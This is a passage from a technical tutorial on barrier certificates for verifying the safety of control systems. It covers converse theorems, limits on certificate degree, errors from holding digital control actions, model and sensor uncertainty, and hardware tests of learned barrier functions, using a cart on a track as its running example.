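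If the sampled problem has a solution but the sum-of-squares problem has none, the cause may be the multipliers. *On Completeness of SDP-Based Barrier Certificate Synthesis over Unbounded Domains* (2023) proves that multipliers of some degree exist for every polynomial certificate that meets the paper's definition on a bounded domain, but they may not exist on an unbounded one. In the paper's example, the system is x′ = x, the certificate is B = −x, and the initial set is described by x³ ≥ 0. The constraint for the initial set then requires x − σ₀x³ to be a sum of squares, which is impossible because its degree is odd for every multiplier σ₀. Describing the same set by x ≥ 0 avoids this, since σ₀ = 1 gives x − x = 0.

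### When a safe system must have a certificate

A *converse theorem* gives conditions under which every safe system has a certificate. In discrete time, every safe system has one. In continuous time, B must also be differentiable, which makes it much harder to determine whether a safe system always has a certificate.

Prajna and Rantzer proved the first such theorem for barrier certificates in 2005. They assume that the vector field is continuously differentiable, that the domain and the initial and unsafe sets are closed and bounded, and that some function strictly decreases along the motion everywhere in the domain. Under these assumptions, the system is safe if and only if some certificate satisfies the whole-domain version. The proof extends the flow argument from the four-state example. If there is no certificate, there is a flow from the initial set to the unsafe set, so some trajectory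 must go from one to the other.

The assumption about a strictly decreasing function excludes many systems. No function can keep decreasing along a run that stands still or returns to its start, so the domain can't contain an equilibrium or a closed orbit. Prajna and Rantzer suggest cutting a small region around the equilibrium out of the domain. This works if the region contains no initial or unsafe states and runs either can't enter it or can't leave it. It doesn't work for the cart, because the cart's equilibrium lies in the initial disc.

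*Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* (Ratschan, 2017) replaces this assumption with *robust safety*. A system is robustly safe if it stays safe even when its rate of change is off by a small amount ε at every moment, in any direction. If the vector field is smooth, the initial and unsafe sets don't touch, and the set of safe states is bounded, every robustly safe system has a certificate for the strict version.

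The construction starts from the set V of all states that the system can reach despite these errors. A run can cross the boundary of V only once, since otherwise a small error could carry the system out of V. With the signs used here, the certificate can therefore be defined as the time left until the run enters V, counted as negative after entry. This time falls by one unit per second, and a smooth approximation of it also falls.

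Robustness matters here because the undamped cart, with u = −p, is safe but has no certificate for the strict version. Its runs are circles in the plane of p and v. Any such B would be at most zero on the circle of radius 0.5 and positive somewhere on the circle of radius 1, so on some circle in between its largest value would be exactly zero. Where B reaches that value, it is at a maximum along the run, so its rate of change is zero and the strict condition fails. For this cart, p² + v² − 0.5 does satisfy the whole-domain version.

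Some safe systems have no certificate under any of the usual versions. Maghenem and Sanfelice (2022), in *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions*, give a smooth example with two variables. The only initial state is an equilibrium, and every other state is unsafe. Infinitely many closed orbits surround the equilibrium, shrinking towards it, and runs between two neighbouring orbits spiral from the inner one to the outer one. If B never increases along runs, its value on each orbit is at most its value on the next orbit inwards, and hence at most its value at the equilibrium. But B must be at most zero at the equilibrium and positive on the orbits, so no such B exists. They show that, under mild assumptions, a time-dependent function B(t, x) can always prove safety.

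For controller design, *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (2024) starts from a set that some locally Lipschitz controller can keep invariant. Any continuously differentiable function that describes this set and has a nonzero gradient on its boundary satisfies a generalised control-barrier condition, so the difficult part is finding the set.

### Why existence says little about size

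None of these theorems gives a formula that a solver could use as a template. Ratschan's construction, for example, requires the reachable set, which barrier certificates are meant to avoid computing. On a bounded domain, polynomials and neural networks can approximate a smooth certificate as closely as needed. A certificate with enough slack therefore has a polynomial or neural counterpart, but the counterpart's degree or size is not known in advance.

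*One Polynomial Field for Every Euler Step and the Flow* (Bournez, 2026) proves that the degree a polynomial certificate needs has no general limit, assuming that the complexity classes P and PSPACE are different, as most computer scientists believe. The proof builds a polynomial system that simulates a computer program with limited memory. One variable enters the unsafe set exactly when the program accepts its input. The number of variables and the degree of the dynamics are the same for every input, and each safe case has a polynomial certificate. If some fixed degree were always enough, a computer could quickly predict the program's answer, and P would equal PSPACE.

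The disturbance these systems tolerate shrinks as the input gets longer, so the theorem leaves open whether systems with a fixed margin are easier. Bournez also notes that the theorem doesn't rule out small certificates for systems with useful structure.

For stability proofs, a polynomial certificate may not exist at any degree. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) describes a stable system, x′ = −x + xy and y′ = −y, that has no polynomial Lyapunov function because its runs can grow too fast far from the origin. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (2026) gives another example, with two variables and cubic dynamics. A bounded domain often removes this obstacle, which is another reason to use one.

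### What a valid certificate guarantees

Suppose a search succeeds and a sound verifier accepts the result. For a fixed controller in continuous time, the certificate then proves that the system is never in the unsafe set, however long it runs, provided that:

- the run starts in the initial set,
- the state always changes as the model allows, for some disturbance within the stated bounds,
- the controller acts at every instant on the true current state, and
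- the run has not left the domain.

The last requirement is unnecessary if B is positive on the boundary of the domain. The other requirements concern the real machine. No solver can check them, and each can fail even if the mathematics is correct.

### Holding the action between updates

The safety filters described earlier needed a tighter condition because a digital controller holds each action until the next update. The same problem affects any continuous-time certificate, since its proof assumes the controller computes and applies its action continuously, as *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) points out.

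The undamped cart shows what can go wrong. In continuous time, p² + v² − 0.5 is a valid certificate, but its Lie derivative is zero everywhere, so it has no margin. If the motor instead holds u = −p for a time h, the next state is

p + hv − h²p/2, v − hp.

This is a linear map with determinant 1 + h²/2. Its eigenvalues are complex conjugates, so p² + v² grows by that factor per step on average, which is 0.005% for h = 0.01 seconds.

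A cart that starts at the edge of the initial disc has p² + v² = 0.25 and can reach the end of the track once this sum has grown to 1. That takes ln 4 / ln 1.00005, or about 27,700 steps, which is 277 seconds. The cart leaves the certificate's region after half that time, so a ten-second simulation would show nothing unusual.

Updating the action ten times as often only postpones the crash to about 46 minutes. If each action also arrives one update late, the crash comes after about 92 seconds.

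Adding damping with u = −p − kv changes the determinant to 1 − kh + h²/2, so the swings shrink when k exceeds h/2, which is 0.005 here. The certificate also has to change, because even with k = 1, p² + v² − 0.5 can rise slightly in one step, as it did for the stepped cart.

The function

B = p² + pv + v² − 0.5

has a strict margin. With k = 1, its Lie derivative is −(p² + pv + v²), which equals −0.5 wherever B = 0. Each step of 0.01 seconds now reduces p² + pv + v² by more than 0.9%, and B never rises above its value at the last update. This remains true for hold times of up to 0.9 seconds, so the certificate proves the digital cart safe with plenty of room.

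Such a margin doesn't protect a controller that updates too slowly. One of Bournez's examples is the system z′ = −3z, which starts between −0.5 and 0.5 and must stay between −1 and 1. In continuous time, the state decays toward zero. But if a controller sets the velocity to −3z and holds it for a full second, the state moves from 0.5 to −1, which is unsafe.

*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) gives a general rule that the margin should be at least the time between updates multiplied by a bound on how fast the barrier function can change. The function then can't change by more than the margin before the next update. Faster updates are still useful because they allow a smaller margin, and a larger one usually requires stronger control actions.

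One can also accept small violations. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that, under its assumptions, a slightly enlarged region stays invariant if the errors caused by holding are small enough. This works because the control-barrier condition also applies outside the region, where it forces B to fall and brings the system back. The undamped cart's B is constant outside the region too, so this effect is absent.

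### Errors in the model and the sensors

The same margin can absorb errors in the model. On the surface B = 0 of the new certificate, the gradient of B has length at most 1.74, so an error of length e in the modelled rate of change can raise the Lie derivative by at most 1.74e. Since the Lie derivative is −0.5 there, B still falls if e is at most 0.28. This covers, for example, a motor that delivers 30% less force than commanded, but all the errors together, including the timing error, have to fit within the same margin.

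For any certificate, dividing the smallest rate of decrease on the surface by the greatest length of the gradient gives a tolerance of this kind. Published certificates rarely include this number, although it is much more informative about a real machine than the fact that the decrease is strict.

Engineers still have to bound the actual error. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* distinguishes uncertainty that more data can reduce, such as an imprecisely known parameter, from disturbances that no amount of data removes. The error is even harder to bound for learned components, because engineers know them only through their inputs and outputs.

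*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) measures the difference between a simulator and the real machine and adds it to the simulator as uncertainty. The method then scores the controller in N random runs of the resulting model. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, the probability that another run scores at least as well as the worst of these is at least 1 − ε. For both the confidence and the probability to reach 99%, 459 runs are enough. This guarantee is weaker than a certificate's because it concerns typical runs of the model, but it accounts for model error using measurements.

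Sensor noise can often be treated as a disturbance. If the cart measures its position with an error e₁ and its velocity with an error e₂, the controller u = −p − v applies −p − v − e₁ − e₂, which has the same effect as a gust of wind of strength e₁ + e₂. So if there is no wind, the certificate found earlier for winds of up to 0.3 also covers measurement errors that add up to at most 0.3.

This argument needs a firm limit on the error, and learned perception rarely has one. A network that estimates the cart's position from camera images may be accurate to within 0.05 on ten thousand test images and off by 0.8 when the sun shines into the lens. The certificate then holds only for images on which the network is accurate, and nobody can list those in advance.

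### Hazards that the specification leaves out

A certificate guarantees only that the system stays out of the unsafe set, which contains only the states someone specified. For the cart, these are the two ends of the track. The certificate p² + v² − 0.5 lets the cart travel up to 0.7 from the centre, so it would still be valid if a person stood on the track at p = 0.6, even though the cart could hit them.

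Adding the person to the unsafe set would fix this, as long as the person stands still. Other hazards can't be expressed until the model has more variables. If the cart carries a hanging load that can swing out and hit something, the state must include the load's angle and angular velocity. If a motor can overheat, the state must include its temperature. No verifier can detect such omissions, so people who know the machine and its surroundings have to review the sets.

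Separate guarantees for two obstacles also don't guarantee safety for both at once. A robot may always have an action that is safe for one pedestrian and an action that is safe for the other, yet have no single action that is safe for both.

### What happened on real machines

*VertexCBF* (2026) tested a learned control barrier function (CBF) on a mobile robot. In ten trials, one or two pedestrians deliberately walked into the robot's path, and it avoided them every time. But in the run the paper shows in detail, the barrier value crossed slightly to the wrong side while the pedestrians passed. The function had been trained for an idealised vehicle, while the real robot's tires slipped, its motors responded imperfectly and its perception was noisy and late.

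The robot still didn't hit anyone, partly because the training had treated the robot and the pedestrians as a few centimetres larger than they are. This padding is a sensible precaution, but its size was chosen by judgement, so the success doesn't show that the proof applied. Ten trials without a collision are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate as high as 26%.

Perception caused more serious trouble in *Case Study* (2019), which ran verified neural controllers on an autonomous racing car. The verification computed reachable sets instead of a certificate, but it relied on the same kind of sensor model. The car steered by lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, and shiny surfaces reflected some of the beams away. The car was safe in roughly 90% of runs when all the reflective surfaces were covered, and it crashed more often when they weren't. The researchers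 could reproduce the lidar faults in simulation, but they couldn't train a controller that coped with them.

By contrast, the controllers from the 2022 work on the gap between simulation and reality succeeded in all the hardware demonstrations, on small wheeled robots and a four-legged robot. Their verification had included measured differences between the simulator and the hardware.

A system can also run without failures because of a part that nobody certified. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) reports no collisions in 576 quadrotor flights with its main barrier function. At hover, this function met its condition on 99.1% of tested states near the barrier's surface. An additional check on each action, with a brake as a fallback, intervened in 2% to 13% of time steps. Without that check, 5 of the 576 flights ended in a collision. The paper acknowledges that its results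 depend on uncertified mechanisms as well as on the barrier.

### Judging a published claim

These questions bring out most of the differences between a published guarantee and a safe machine. The answers in the table are for the learned controllers in the 2025 review by Edwards and colleagues:

| Question | Edwards and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Which states are unsafe, and where may runs start? | The user specifies both sets |
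| Which version of the decrease condition does the proof use? | The strict one, at states where B = 0 |
| Does a sound method check every state? | Yes, an SMT solver |
| Does the guarantee cover every run, or only most of them? | Every run of the model, for unlimited time |
| Which model and which disturbances does it cover? | A known differential equation without disturbances |
| What happens at the edge of the domain? | The printed proof doesn't deal with it |
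| What does the controller measure? | The exact state |
| How often does the controller act? | Continuously |
| Is the certified controller the one that acts? | Yes, without a filter or a backup |
| Did anyone test it on a real machine? | No, the tests are computational benchmarks |

When the tool succeeds, a solver has checked the learned controller itself at every state of the domain, which is far stronger evidence than a low collision rate in simulation. This supports a strong claim about the models, but not the same claim about a machine with a digital controller and imperfect sensors. The strict inequality leaves some margin if the surface B = 0 is bounded, but the method doesn't require the margin to be any particular size. A user who needs a particular margin can ask the solver to prove that the Lie derivative is at most −0.1, say, instead of merely negative, and then compare the resulting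 tolerance with the errors of the real machine.

The proof also relies on the motion pointing inwards along the whole border of the region B ≤ 0. But part of that border may lie on the edge of the domain, which is how the oscillating cart escaped earlier. To rule this out, it is enough to verify with one more solver query that B is positive everywhere on that edge.
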